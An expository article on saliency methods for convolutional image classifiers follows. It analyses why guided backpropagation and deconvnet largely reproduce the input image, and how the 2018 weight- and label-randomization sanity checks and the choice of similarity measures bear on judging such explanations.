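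Nie and colleagues state the result for the gradient map in their second theorem: in a random network with many filters it is approximately Gaussian noise with mean zero. Adding more filters does not help. The image part of a guided backpropagation picture grows in proportion to N, while its random part grows only in proportion to √N, so the image eventually dominates. The gradient map has only the random part. (Deconvnet also produces noise in this network, because it does not apply the masks, but pooling changes that.)

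A random network's logit depends on the pixels in a random way, so a noisy gradient map is accurate. The guided backpropagation image, however, is misleading if we read it as a map of which pixels matter to the logit.

An exact relation underlies these averages and holds for any weights in this three-layer network, random or trained. If we multiply a backward picture by the image, pixel by pixel, and add up the products, the total for the gradient map is the logit itself. In the example, class A has the logit 3 − 4.95 + 4 − 0.71 = 1.34, and the product of (1, −0.41) with (3, 4) is also 1.34. For guided backpropagation, the total is the sum of only the logit's positive terms, here 3 + 4 = 7. This sum can't be negative, so a guided backpropagation picture in such a network never points away from the image, whatever class we select. In many dimensions this guarantee is weak by itself, because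 even nearly perpendicular pictures satisfy it. Random filters make the alignment much stronger because the parts perpendicular to the image cancel.

Gaussian weights make the integral easy, but the argument holds for any weight distribution that is isotropic, meaning the same in every direction. The perpendicular parts then cancel by symmetry, whatever the lengths of the filters. Zheng and colleagues base their 2025 theory on isotropy. In their experiments with random networks, the pictures aligned with the input image under every randomization method they tried.

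### From patches back to the image

To get the whole picture, we place every patch's contribution at its location and add them where they overlap. Apart from an overall factor, the expected picture is

Σⱼ yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖, with each term at the location of its patch

The sum divides each patch by its own norm. If all the norms are equal, the sum is proportional to the image multiplied by the number of patches that cover each pixel. That number is constant except near the edges, where fewer patches overlap, so the picture is approximately x elsewhere, as the theorem states. In a photograph, however, a dark patch has a smaller norm than a bright one, and dividing by the norm makes the two equally strong. The program also rescales the finished picture, but it uses one factor for all pixels, so this cannot restore the differences between patches.

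A row of eight pixels shows the effect. Let the values be 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, and let each patch consist of two neighbouring pixels. The patches (1, 1) and (4, 4) both become (0.71, 0.71) after division by their norms. Only the patch across the boundary, (1, 4), contains a difference in brightness, and it becomes (0.24, 0.97). Adding the overlapping patches gives

0.71, 1.41, 1.41, 0.95, 1.68, 1.41, 1.41, 0.71

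The values at the two ends are low because only one patch covers each of those pixels. In the interior, the dark and bright areas both have the value 1.41, although one was four times as bright as the other. The boundary between them still shows as a dip followed by a peak. So the calculation predicts a picture that keeps edges and textures but evens out differences in brightness between smooth areas. If the program first subtracts an average colour from the photograph, as is common, areas lighter and darker than the average still have opposite signs.

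The patch norms are missing because the masks do not depend on them. If a patch becomes twice as bright, every product w·y doubles but none changes sign, so the masks stay the same. *One-bit compressed sensing with partial Gaussian circulant matrices* (2017) explains the same limit in signal reconstruction. If a device records only whether each measurement is above or below zero, the energy of the signal is lost and only its direction can be recovered. In an image, this applies to each patch separately, since each has its own set of masks. The reconstruction keeps the relative strength of neighbouring pixels within each patch, and the overlap between patches joins these local patterns into a whole.

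Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt, who published his own analysis of backward rules the following year, for pointing out an error in their proof of the theorem on guided backpropagation. The revised proof still describes inactive filters incorrectly. It projects them onto the plane perpendicular to the patch, but a ReLU that is off reduces their contribution to zero. Both versions average to zero, so the mean is correct and the mistake does not affect the theorem.

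The mistake has little effect on the gradient map. It adds an image-dependent term to the variance, and Nie and colleagues argue that this term is negligible when the image is large. Correctly setting the inactive contributions to zero removes the term. The average and variance of a random network's gradient map are then the same for every photograph, which supports their conclusion more strongly than their own proof does.

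### How many filters it takes

Everything so far concerns averages, and a real network has a limited number of filters. Nie and colleagues estimate the number needed with a result they take from Lugosi and Mendelson (2017), in *Sub-Gaussian estimators of the mean of a random vector*. If we average N independent random vectors, the expected squared distance from the true mean is Tr(Σ)/N, where Tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the vector's entries. A filter has p entries, so this sum grows in proportion to p. To bring the distance below ε, the network needs a number of filters of the order

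N ≈ p/ε²

For filters of 3 × 3 × 3 weights and ε = 0.1, this is 27/0.01 = 2,700. In a fully connected layer, each hidden neuron has a weight for every number in the image, so its patch is the whole image. For an image of 64 × 64 pixels with three colours, p is 12,288, and the same formula gives about 1.2 million hidden neurons. Nie and colleagues conclude that the two main causes of the crisp pictures are the backward ReLU and local connections, meaning filters that cover only a small patch.

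They tested this on a photograph of a tabby cat. Their random convolutional network had 256 filters of 7 × 7 × 3 weights, which moved across the 224 × 224 image in steps of two pixels. Guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat, while the gradient map was noise. When they replaced the convolutional layer with 4,096 fully connected hidden neurons, guided backpropagation also produced only noise.

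Next they varied the size of both networks. They had to shrink the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels for the fully connected network, because the computation would otherwise have been too large. The pictures improved as they added filters or hidden neurons. But even with 70,000 hidden neurons, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than the convolutional network with 64 filters.

The formula p/ε² gives only an order of magnitude, and it treats each patch in isolation. We can make the estimate more precise with a result from signal processing. *High-dimensional estimation with geometric constraints* (Plan, Vershynin and Yudovina, 2014) studies how to recover an unknown signal from random measurement vectors when each observation depends on its vector only through the vector's dot product with the signal. The simplest estimator in the paper multiplies each measurement vector by its observation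 and averages the results. Guided backpropagation does the same at a single patch, with the filters as the measurement vectors and max(v, 0) · 1[w·y > 0] as the observations.

Plan and colleagues prove that such an average points in the direction of the signal, and they give its exact expected squared error. With the guided backpropagation rule and c = 1, the average has length 1/(2π) and the expected squared error is (p/4 − 1/(4π²))/N. Dividing the error by the squared length gives the strength of the noise relative to the image:

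noise/image = (π²p − 1)/N ≈ 10p/N

The standard deviation c cancels, so the ratio is the same for any c. For 2,700 filters of 27 weights, the ratio is about 0.1, so the patch is clear. For the gradient map, the average has length zero, so the ratio is infinite for any N.

For the 256 filters of 147 weights in the experiment, however, the ratio is 5.7, which means that noise is much stronger than the image at each single patch. The picture is still recognizable because the patches overlap. Each pixel lies in about twelve patches, and the image parts of their contributions reinforce one another. The random parts largely don't, because the pixel is under a different weight of the filter in each patch. On average a pixel lies in pJ/d patches, so overlap divides the ratio by this number:

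noise/image ≈ π²p/N × d/(pJ) = π² · d/(N·J)

The filter size p has dropped out. N·J is the number of neurons in the convolutional layer, since each of the N filters has one neuron at each of the J positions. What counts for the noise in the final picture is therefore how many hidden neurons there are for each number in the image. This is a rough estimate, because it assumes patches with similar norms and errors that are nearly uncorrelated. Applied to the networks in the experiment, it gives the following:

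| Random network | Image | Hidden neurons | Estimated noise/image | Guided backpropagation picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 256 filters | 224 × 224 | 3.0 million | 0.5 | recognizable |
| Convolutional, 64 filters | 224 × 224 | 760,000 | 2.0 | better than with 70,000 fully connected neurons |
| Fully connected | 224 × 224 | 4,096 | 360 | noise |
| Fully connected | 64 × 64 | 70,000 | 1.7 | worse than with 64 filters |

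The estimate agrees with the clear success in the first row and the clear failure in the third. It also suggests that the comparison between 64 filters and 70,000 hidden neurons is less one-sided than it looks, because each filter works at nearly 12,000 positions, which makes 760,000 neurons in total. The noise at each pixel should therefore be about equally strong in the two pictures, yet Nie and colleagues found the convolutional one clearly better. Image size may explain this, since the larger picture has twelve times as many pixels, and a viewer who averages over neighbouring pixels can make out a cat despite considerable noise. Nie and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and gave no numerical score for this comparison, so it is hard to separate the effect of local connections from that of image size.

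Local connections still matter in practice because they allow many hidden neurons with few weights. The 64 filters have 9,408 weights in total, while the 70,000 fully connected neurons have 860 million and handle a much smaller image. To match the 64 filters on the full photograph, a fully connected layer would need about 760,000 neurons with 150,528 weights each, or more than 100 billion weights. A convolutional network has enough neurons in its first layer without anyone intending it, which is why ordinary image classifiers have this property and fully connected ones of practical size do not.

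The idea that random weights can preserve an input predates 2018. *Why are deep nets reversible* (2015) used it to explain why networks can run in reverse. The explanation rests on the hypothesis that even trained weights, taken as a whole, behave like random numbers. If architecture alone preserves so much of the input, recovering an image from a trained layer is weak evidence of what the layer has learned. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) therefore uses a random layer as the baseline. It compares how well input patches can be recovered from a pretrained layer and from a random layer that received the same patches, and finds that the difference varies from model to model.

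## What pooling, depth and training change

The theorem on guided backpropagation applies to a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and no pooling. Real image classifiers pool their feature maps, have many layers and are trained. Nie and colleagues extend their analysis to pooling, depth and training, but they rely more on approximation and observation as the networks become more realistic.

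### Deconvnet without pooling

In the random three-layer network, deconvnet's picture contains nothing from the photograph. Deconvnet ignores the masks, so at patch j all the filters together contribute

Σᵢ max(vᵢⱼ, 0) · wᵢ

and no pixel value appears in this sum. A trained network without pooling has the same limitation. Samek and colleagues give an example with handwritten digits in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. When a digit is slightly rotated, the deconvnet picture does not adapt to the rotation.

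According to the second theorem of Nie and colleagues, deconvnet's picture in the random network is Gaussian noise, independent from pixel to pixel. Their proof adds the variances of the patches as if the patches were uncorrelated. This is correct for the gradient map, because its class weights average to zero. But deconvnet keeps only the positive class weights, and every patch uses the same filters. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests that part of the picture is a repeated texture.

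Each class weight that passes the backward ReLU can be split into its average, c/√(2π), and a deviation from that average. The average is the same for all filters and patches, so it adds the same small tile at every patch:

tile = c/√(2π) · Σᵢ wᵢ

The deviations vary between patches and produce noise. The mean square of max(v, 0) is c²/2 and the square of its average is c²/(2π), so the tile accounts for 1/π, or about 32%, of the expected variance. The contributions at any two patches therefore have a correlation of about 0.32, however far apart the patches are.

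The tile's appearance in the picture depends on how far the filters move at each step. In a row of pixels with the tile (2, −1, 3), filters that move one pixel at a time give every pixel away from the ends 2 − 1 + 3 = 4, which is a flat tint. Filters that move two pixels at a time give the pixels alternating values of 2 + 3 = 5 and −1. The filters in the tabby cat experiment moved two pixels at a time, so the texture should repeat every two pixels. A viewer could easily mistake such a fine pattern for noise, which is how Nie and colleagues describe the picture.

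The strength of the noise should vary in a regular pattern too. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains that deconvolution covers some pixels more often than others when the filter's width is not a multiple of its step. With 7 by 7 filters and steps of two, a pixel lies in 16, 12 or 9 patches, depending on its position. The paper reports checkerboards of this kind in image generators that still had random weights.

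### What the switches add

A pooling layer makes deconvnet's image depend on the photograph. Suppose a filter's products with four neighbouring patches are 3, 1, −2 and −4. The ReLU turns them into 3, 1, 0 and 0, and max pooling keeps the 3. In the backward pass, the switch sends the signal to the patch with the 3, and deconvnet adds the filter there if the signal is positive. Guided backpropagation does the same, because the ReLU mask is 1 wherever the largest value is positive.

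In this network the two methods differ only when a filter has a negative product with all four patches. The ReLU outputs are then all zero, and the program breaks the tie by a convention, such as choosing the first position. Guided backpropagation applies the mask and adds nothing, while deconvnet adds the filter even though its product with the chosen patch is negative.

How often all four products are negative depends on the photograph. If the products were independent, it would happen in 1 case out of 16. But neighbouring patches overlap and look alike, so their products tend to have the same sign. In a perfectly even area the four patches are identical, and all four products are negative half the time. In such an area, deconvnet adds every filter with a positive signal, whether or not it matched the patch, and the image part averages to zero. Deconvnet can therefore recover a photograph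 only where neighbouring patches differ, while guided backpropagation can use the masks everywhere.

Nie and colleagues state the result more loosely, arguing that with a suitable window size, a neuron very probably wins the pooling if and only if it was on. This can't be literally true, since on average two of the four neurons are on and only one can win. But the copying only requires that the winner was usually on. They acknowledge that exceptions occur at any window size, so deconvnet, unlike guided backpropagation, never recovers the image perfectly, however many filters the network has. They suspect that this causes the odd texture in deconvnet pictures. The convention for ties may contribute, because it places the wrongly added filters on a regular grid.

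Adding max pooling to the random network made the cat appear in the deconvnet picture, which had been noise before. The gradient map remained noise, and the guided backpropagation picture hardly changed. Pooling was the only difference between the two networks, so this is strong evidence that the pooling switches supply the image in deconvnet.

Samek and colleagues had already raised the idea in 2015, when they wrote that, apart from the classifier's output, unpooling seemed to be the only step at which deconvnet uses information from the photograph. Nie and colleagues also credit Odena and colleagues, but Odena's group made a different point about pooling, which they believed causes an irregular, fine-grained pattern in gradients.

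### More layers

In a deeper network, the signal that reaches a first-layer neuron is no longer a single random class weight. It is a sum over the neurons t of the second layer:

u = Σₜ γₜ · mₜ · max(rₜ, 0)

Here γₜ is the weight connecting the first-layer neuron to neuron t, mₜ is the mask of neuron t, and rₜ is the backward signal reaching it from above. The mask and the kept signal are never negative, so the weight determines the sign of each term. If there are many weights and they are random with mean zero, the sum is approximately Gaussian with mean zero. Nie and colleagues conclude that u behaves like the class weight v in the three-layer network, and that the earlier theorems hold at any depth.

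This argument treats γₜ as independent of mₜ and rₜ, which isn't exactly true because γₜ helps determine whether neuron t was on. Nie and colleagues consider the effect negligible, since a neuron in a large network has many inputs and one weight rarely determines whether the neuron is on.

But small dependences can add up, which is how the image is recovered in the first layer. A single weight has little influence on a filter's mask, but the active filters on average point towards the patch. In the second layer, the active filters should likewise point on average towards their input, which is the output of the first layer. In guided backpropagation, u therefore has a positive average at first-layer neurons that were on, and the average is larger where the neuron responded more strongly. If both layers have the same number of neurons, the noise estimate for the three-layer network puts the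 squared size of the noise at π², or about ten, times that of this systematic part, so the noise is typically about three times as large.

The error favours their conclusion. First-layer filters that matched the photograph well receive a positive signal somewhat more often, so the backward ReLU keeps more of them and the copy of the photograph should improve. In the gradient map, the signals from the layers above keep both signs, so the systematic part cancels and the map is still noise.

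Their pictures from deep random networks are consistent with this. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and deconvnet both reproduced the photograph down to fine details, while the gradient map was noise. They also tried ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network whose skip connections carry a layer's output past the next few layers and add it back in. The results were similar, except for a grid-like texture.

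Nie and colleagues suggest that the skip connections cause the grid, but leave the question to future work. Another possible cause is that ResNet-50 mostly shrinks its maps by moving filters in steps of two, which Odena and colleagues explain can produce checkerboards in gradients. VGG-16 shrinks its maps only by pooling. Removing the skip connections while keeping the steps of two could separate the two explanations.

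### What trained filters leave out

The theorems need random filters because these point in every direction, which trained filters don't. Suppose a patch has two pixels and the network has three filters, at 20°, 45° and 70°. A filter responds only to patches less than 90° away from it, so every ReLU is off for a patch between 160° and 290°, and guided backpropagation leaves that patch's place in the picture empty. Nie and colleagues call such a range of directions a dead zone. The eight evenly spaced filters in the earlier example have no dead zone.

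Many first-layer filters in trained networks respond to edges, so Nie and colleagues argue that the first layer probably removes patches without edges, and that higher layers remove further patches that lack certain patterns. A patch appears in the picture only if an active path connects it to the logit. They call the result partial image recovery.

The weights of an edge filter also add up to roughly zero, because the filter compares one side of an edge with the other. A guided backpropagation picture is a sum of first-layer filters, so if all of them are edge filters, the picture can't contain an evenly bright area, whichever neurons were on. This probably explains part of why a random VGG-16 produces detailed copies and a trained one produces outlines.

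To see how much of the trained network's picture is simply edges, Nie and colleagues subtracted the value of each pixel's left neighbour from its own. For a row of pixels 1, 1, 4, 4, this gives a 3 at the boundary and zeros elsewhere. On three photographs, the result looked very much like guided backpropagation at first glance. The main difference was that the subtraction marked edges everywhere, including parts of the background that guided backpropagation left out.

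### How the class disappears

In VGG-16, the last convolutional block outputs 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers to fc1, the first of three fully connected layers. Each of the 4,096 neurons in fc1 has a weight for every number. All information about the selected class enters the backward pass above the convolutional layers, so it must pass through fc1 to reach the pixels.

Nie and colleagues plotted histograms of the weights of two fc1 neurons, which they picked at random. Both histograms were narrow, approximately Gaussian and very similar. From this they infer that guided backpropagation, or deconvnet with pooling, gives almost the same picture F(x) for every fc1 neuron. The picture for a logit is then a sum of nearly identical pictures, each multiplied by zero or a positive number:

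picture for class k ≈ F(x) · Σₘ hₘₖ

where hₘₖ is the signal that class k sends to fc1 neuron m after the backward ReLU. The class affects only the total Σₘ hₘₖ, which changes the brightness of the whole picture, and the program removes this factor when it rescales the picture for display.

The histograms cover only two neurons in one network, and the inference from them is not a proof. A histogram shows how often each weight occurs but not where. For example, the weights (3, −1, 2, −2) and (−2, 2, −1, 3) have identical histograms but point in nearly opposite directions. The formula also adds up the images of separate fc1 neurons, which is not exact because the backward ReLUs in the convolutional layers make the backward pass nonlinear.

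The gradient map uses the same fc1 weights, so if similar histograms were enough to remove the class information, they would remove it from the gradient map too. The backward ReLU must therefore matter, and a small example shows how. Suppose three fc1 neurons have the similar two-pixel pictures (5, 3), (5, 4) and (4, 5), and that pictures add. The signals reaching these neurons are (2, −1, −1) for class A and (−1, 2, −1) for class B.

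| Treatment of negative signals | Class A | Class B | Angle between the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | (1, −3) | (2 · 5 − 5 − 4, 2 · 4 − 3 − 5) = (1, 0) | 72° |
| Set to zero | (10, 6) | (10, 8) | 8° |

The negative signals cancel most of what the three pictures have in common, which makes the differences between the classes visible. When the backward ReLU removes those signals, the common part dominates both sums. Similar fc1 pictures can therefore make the classes look alike in guided backpropagation while the gradient map still differs between them. The example doesn't explain why the fc1 pictures would be similar.

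### VGG-16 with partly trained weights

In one series of tests to find out which layers shape guided backpropagation pictures, Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left all later layers random. The more convolutional layers had trained weights, the more of the background disappeared. With trained weights up to conv5-1, the eleventh of the thirteen convolutional layers, the picture was almost the same as that of the fully trained network.

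Guided backpropagation images therefore do depend on some of what the network has learned. The learned weights in the convolutional layers determine which parts of the photograph remain. The weights in the fully connected layers, which combine features into class scores, make almost no visible difference. This is consistent with the method's insensitivity to class, since selecting another class also changes the signal only above the convolutional layers.

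In another series they loaded all the trained weights except those of a single layer:

| Layer with random weights | Guided backpropagation picture |
|---|---|
| conv1-1, the first convolutional layer | blurry |
| conv3-1, the fifth | clean, with much of the background |
| conv5-1, the eleventh | clean, without background |

They conclude that earlier convolutional layers have more influence on the picture than later ones. The position of a layer may account for some of this. Random weights in conv1-1 change the input of every later layer to values unlike those in training, so all the masks and switches above conv1-1 change too. Random weights in conv5-1 leave the masks and switches of the ten layers below it unchanged. Randomizing conv1-1 also blurs the picture directly, because the picture is a sum of conv1-1 filters and random filters contain no clean edges.

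Nie and colleagues judged both series by eye on a handful of photographs. This is enough to establish large effects, such as the disappearance of the background, but it could miss small differences between the last few layers.

### Measuring the difference between two classes

The class comparison was based on the distances between the pictures for two random logits, measured on 10,000 photographs in both a random and a trained VGG-16. The gradient map had by far the largest average distance in both networks. In the trained network, deconvnet's average was slightly larger than guided backpropagation's.

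For two pictures scaled to length 1, the distance depends only on the cosine r of the angle between them:

distance = √(2 − 2r)

Identical pictures have distance 0, unrelated ones 1.41 and opposite ones 2. The random VGG-16 cannot recognize anything, yet its gradient maps are far apart because they are nearly unrelated samples of noise. A small distance can therefore show that a method is insensitive to class, but a large one does not show that the maps highlight the right pixels for each class.

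*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) repeats the distance measurement for two fixed classes and includes a case where the score is misleading. For deep Taylor decomposition, another backward method, the two classes' maps were sometimes almost identical. In other cases, one class had a negative logit and its map was completely blank. The distance was then large, even though the method had not located anything different for the two classes.

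*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) measures the correlation, rather than the distance, between the maps for the classes with the highest and lowest confidence, on two datasets and two networks. Guided backpropagation had the worst class sensitivity of the methods tested, and its maps for "cat" and "bed" were almost identical. The gradient map did better. Methods that alter parts of the image and measure the effect on the score did better still, and their maps for the two classes were negatively correlated.

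Gu and Tresp (2019) argue in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* that guided backpropagation maps still contain some information about the class. They used photographs showing objects of several classes and made a map for each class. When they recorded only whether each pixel passed the filtering, the maps for two classes agreed almost everywhere. Before rescaling, however, the maps' average values differed by up to 80%, so one map could be five times as bright as another.

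The formula F(x) · Σₘ hₘₖ predicts a difference in overall brightness, so this measurement alone does not contradict Nie and colleagues. But Gu and Tresp also scaled the two maps to the same total in each colour channel, subtracted one from the other and kept the positive differences. On images altered to mislead the network, disturbing the pixels that the resulting map marked as relevant restored the network's accuracy better than using the other maps did. This suggests that the relative brightness of the pixels retains a little information about the class, though a viewer comparing two nearly identical pictures wouldn't see it.

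### The panda and the busby

Nie and colleagues also used altered images of this kind to test whether the pictures depend on the predicted class. They applied the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that increases the network's error, to a photograph of a panda. The image still looked like a panda to a person, but VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably. The guided backpropagation and deconvnet pictures remained almost the same, as one would expect if they were copies of the image, which had hardly changed.

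Gu and Tresp obtained a different result with three kinds of attack on VGG-16. They report that, for each existing method they compared, the maps of the original and altered images looked the same. Both groups judged the maps by eye. Both found guided backpropagation insensitive, so they disagree only about how the gradient map behaves.

### Does the gradient map depend on the class?

Nie and colleagues found the gradient map highly class-sensitive and cite Mahendran and Vedaldi for the same observation. However, the gradient map barely changed in the 2016 test of neuron selection. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020), which Vedaldi co-authored, cites the 2016 paper as finding that all three methods tend to be class-insensitive.

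The attack on the panda shows that the gradient maps of different logits cannot all be identical. The fast gradient sign method follows the derivative of the training error, which for a softmax classifier is

Σₖ (pₖ − tₖ) · gₖ

where gₖ is the gradient map of logit k with its signs, pₖ is the probability of class k, and tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The factors pₖ − tₖ add up to zero. If every gₖ were the same, the whole sum would be zero and the attack would have no direction to follow. This doesn't tell us how large the differences are, but the distances over 10,000 images indicate that they are large.

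Two maps may still look similar to a viewer. Suppose an image has six pixels, the first four cover an object, and the maps are (3, −2, −3, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 3, −2, −3, 0, 0). Scaled to length 1, they are 1.41 apart, as if they were unrelated, but both have strong values over the object and zeros elsewhere. Without the signs, which are also dropped when the original gradient map is displayed, they become (3, 2, 3, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 3, 2, 3, 0, 0), and the distance falls to 0.39. In a small printed picture, both look like a fuzzy patch in the same place.

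So the two findings probably concern different properties. The region that a gradient map highlights seems to depend little on the class, because the masks block the signal in the same places for every logit. Within that region, the sign and strength at each pixel depend strongly on the class. An example in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, which uses a photograph of a dog and a cat, supports this reading. The smoothed gradient map changed with the class, but the one for "cat" highlighted both animals. Rebuffi and colleagues also found that features become less class-sensitive towards the input layer, where the gradient map is made.

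The explanation remains untested because neither the 2016 nor the 2018 experiment measured location separately from pixel values. One could measure location by taking the absolute values of both maps, blurring them and computing their correlation. A fair comparison would also apply both measures to the same network, since the two experiments used different ones.

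## The 2018 randomization tests

Nie and colleagues gave VGG-16 random weights to check a theory about copying, and they judged the resulting pictures by eye. Later in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues turned weight randomization into a test for any method that explains a network's output by highlighting pixels. They added a second test that scrambles the training labels, and they measured the similarity of the pictures numerically. Both tests rely on the idea that a picture cannot explain something the network has learned if destroying that knowledge leaves the picture unchanged.

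### Replacing the weights

In the weight-randomization test, we compare two pictures made from the same photograph. We make the first by applying the method under test to a trained network, and the second by applying it again after replacing some of the network's weights with random numbers.

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they randomized the output layer, then also the layer below it, and so on until no learned weights remained. Their main network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that puts the correct class among its top five guesses 93.9% of the time. They randomized it in 17 stages, from the logits down to the first convolutional layer, replacing all the trainable parameters in one block of layers at each stage. In independent randomization, they randomized a single layer and kept the trained weights everywhere else, which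 isolates that layer's influence on the picture.

They also tested small networks on two sets of tiny greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothes). One network had two convolutional layers and classified 99.2% of the MNIST test digits correctly. Another had only fully connected layers and reached 98.7%. The new weights came from a Gaussian distribution with the extremes cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

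Suppose a method produces the same picture of a bird for a trained network that recognizes the bird and for a copy that guesses because its output layer is random. Since the picture doesn't show which network it came from, it can't help anyone find out why the copy fails. Adebayo and colleagues therefore conclude that such a method is unsuitable for debugging a network. They allow that it may still reveal something about the architecture, which randomization leaves intact.

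A method can pass these tests and still be a poor one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* both treat passing as a necessary condition for an explanation. Others dispute that failing always shows a fault in the method. Binder et al. (2022) object that top-down randomization leaves part of the network's activity unchanged, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task.

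### Shuffling the labels

For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly permuted the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might carry the label 7. They trained a new network of the same architecture until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. Because the labels were now unrelated to the images, the network could only memorize them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then made pictures for the same test images with this network and with one trained on the correct labels.

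"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" illustrates the reasoning with medical scans. If an explanation stays the same when we assign diagnoses to CT scans at random, it did not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

A network trained on shuffled labels has learned weights, unlike a randomized one. A conference reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper pointed out that the features that help a network memorize an image may also help classify it. If the pictures from networks trained on true and shuffled labels look similar, that is therefore weaker evidence against a method than similar pictures in the weight test, although the reviewer agreed that one would hope to see a difference.

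### Measuring similarity

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity:

- **Rank correlation with signs.** Sort the pixels of each picture from the lowest value to the highest and correlate their positions in the two orders. The result is 1 if the orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
- **Rank correlation without signs.** Take absolute values first, so that a pixel with −5 ranks as high as one with +5.
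- **Structural similarity (SSIM).** Move a small window over both pictures, here 5 by 5 pixels, and compare the average, the contrast and the pattern of the values inside it.
- **Histograms of gradients (HOG).** Divide each picture into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, count the directions in which brightness changes within each cell, and correlate the counts. "Gradient" here means a change in brightness between neighbouring pixels of the picture, not a derivative of the logit.

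To find out how similar unrelated images score, the researchers compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and noise images with each other. Nearly every average similarity score was within 0.005 of zero. The largest was 0.078, for the HOG measure on two noise images.

Whether we keep the signs can reverse the verdict on a method. Suppose an image has five pixels with the values 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the derivative at each pixel is either +1 or −1. Gradient-times-input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value:

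| | Derivatives | Gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 | 5, −4, 3, −2, 1 |
| Randomized network | +1, +1, −1, +1, −1 | 5, 4, −3, 2, −1 |

The rank correlation between the two products is 0 when their signs are kept. Taking absolute values turns both products into 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, which is the image itself regardless of what the network has learned, so the correlation becomes 1.

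### A dispute about the signs

An earlier version of the study, the 2018 workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had run into this problem. In it, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomized weights but did not shuffle labels. They used 200 test images per dataset and a single measure, rank correlation on absolute values.

Guided backpropagation did not change at any stage. For the gradient map and integrated gradients, the correlation fell at first, then stayed steady as the researchers randomized the middle of Inception v3. (Integrated gradients averages the derivative over a series of images running from a blank baseline to the photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline.) The researchers drew the broad conclusion that networks with random and learned weights produce similar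 explanations. They suggested that the lower layers dominate the pictures and that the architecture largely shapes what those layers compute.

In *A Note about*, a reply to the workshop paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed the result for integrated gradients on MNIST to the choice of measure. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns each of them an attribution of exactly zero, for any network. These pixels tie for the lowest rank in both pictures, which raises the correlation.

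They showed that two unrelated lists of positive random numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if both are zero in the same half of their positions. The effect is easy to calculate. If a share p of the positions is nonzero and the list is long, the expected correlation is

3(1 − p) / (3(1 − p) + p²)

If two saliency maps are zero on the same pixels and have independent positive values on the remaining fraction p, their Spearman rank correlation is 0.86 for p = 0.5 and 0.98 for p = 0.2, as in MNIST. A correlation close to 1 is therefore almost no evidence of what the network has learned.

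When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random and levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying an MNIST image by random numbers gave almost the same value, 0.424, so the remaining similarity comes from multiplying by the image. When they included all the pixels and kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.0.

Their reply covers only integrated gradients, and they state that they have not shown explanation methods to be trustworthy. The objection about signs is weak for guided backpropagation, because the backward ReLU preserves each first-layer filter's polarity. The longer paper addresses their criticism and reports rank correlation both with and without signs.

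The random masks used to calibrate the measures would not have revealed the problem, because noise covers the whole image and leaves no shared blank areas. SSIM may have a similar weakness, because the small constants that prevent division by zero in its formula make two nearly blank windows count as almost identical.

### Results of the weight test

Grad-CAM, one of the methods in the table, makes a coarse heat map from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It multiplies each map by the average derivative of the logit with respect to that map's values, adds the results and sets negative sums to zero. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this heat map by the guided backpropagation picture, pixel by pixel. Adebayo and colleagues found three patterns among the methods.

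| Method | After weight randomization, as reported in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Gradient map | changes |
| Grad-CAM | changes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient-times-input | the object stays visible, but the signs become unrelated |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | almost no change |

Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input maps still showed the outline of a junco, a small songbird, after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. Yet the rank correlation between the original and randomized maps, computed with the signs of their values kept, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, following the same curve as for the plain gradient map. Randomizing single layers gave a similar result. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, also saw this in VGG-19, where gradient-times-input still showed a bird whichever layer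 they randomized.

Adebayo and colleagues explain the persistent outline with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Its gradient map is just the list of weights, so random weights give noise. Gradient-times-input gives the image multiplied by noise, and a bird remains recognizable in that. (For integrated gradients with a black baseline, their derivation gives half this product. The factor of one half is a slip, since the scores should add up to the change in the output, but it vanishes when the picture is rescaled.)

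Grad-CAM's result depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues count it among the methods that pass, but its SSIM curve for Inception v3 is close to those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, at the top of the plot. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often zero over large areas, which may explain the high score. The paper sets no threshold for passing, so deciding whether a method passes partly requires judging which measure suits it.

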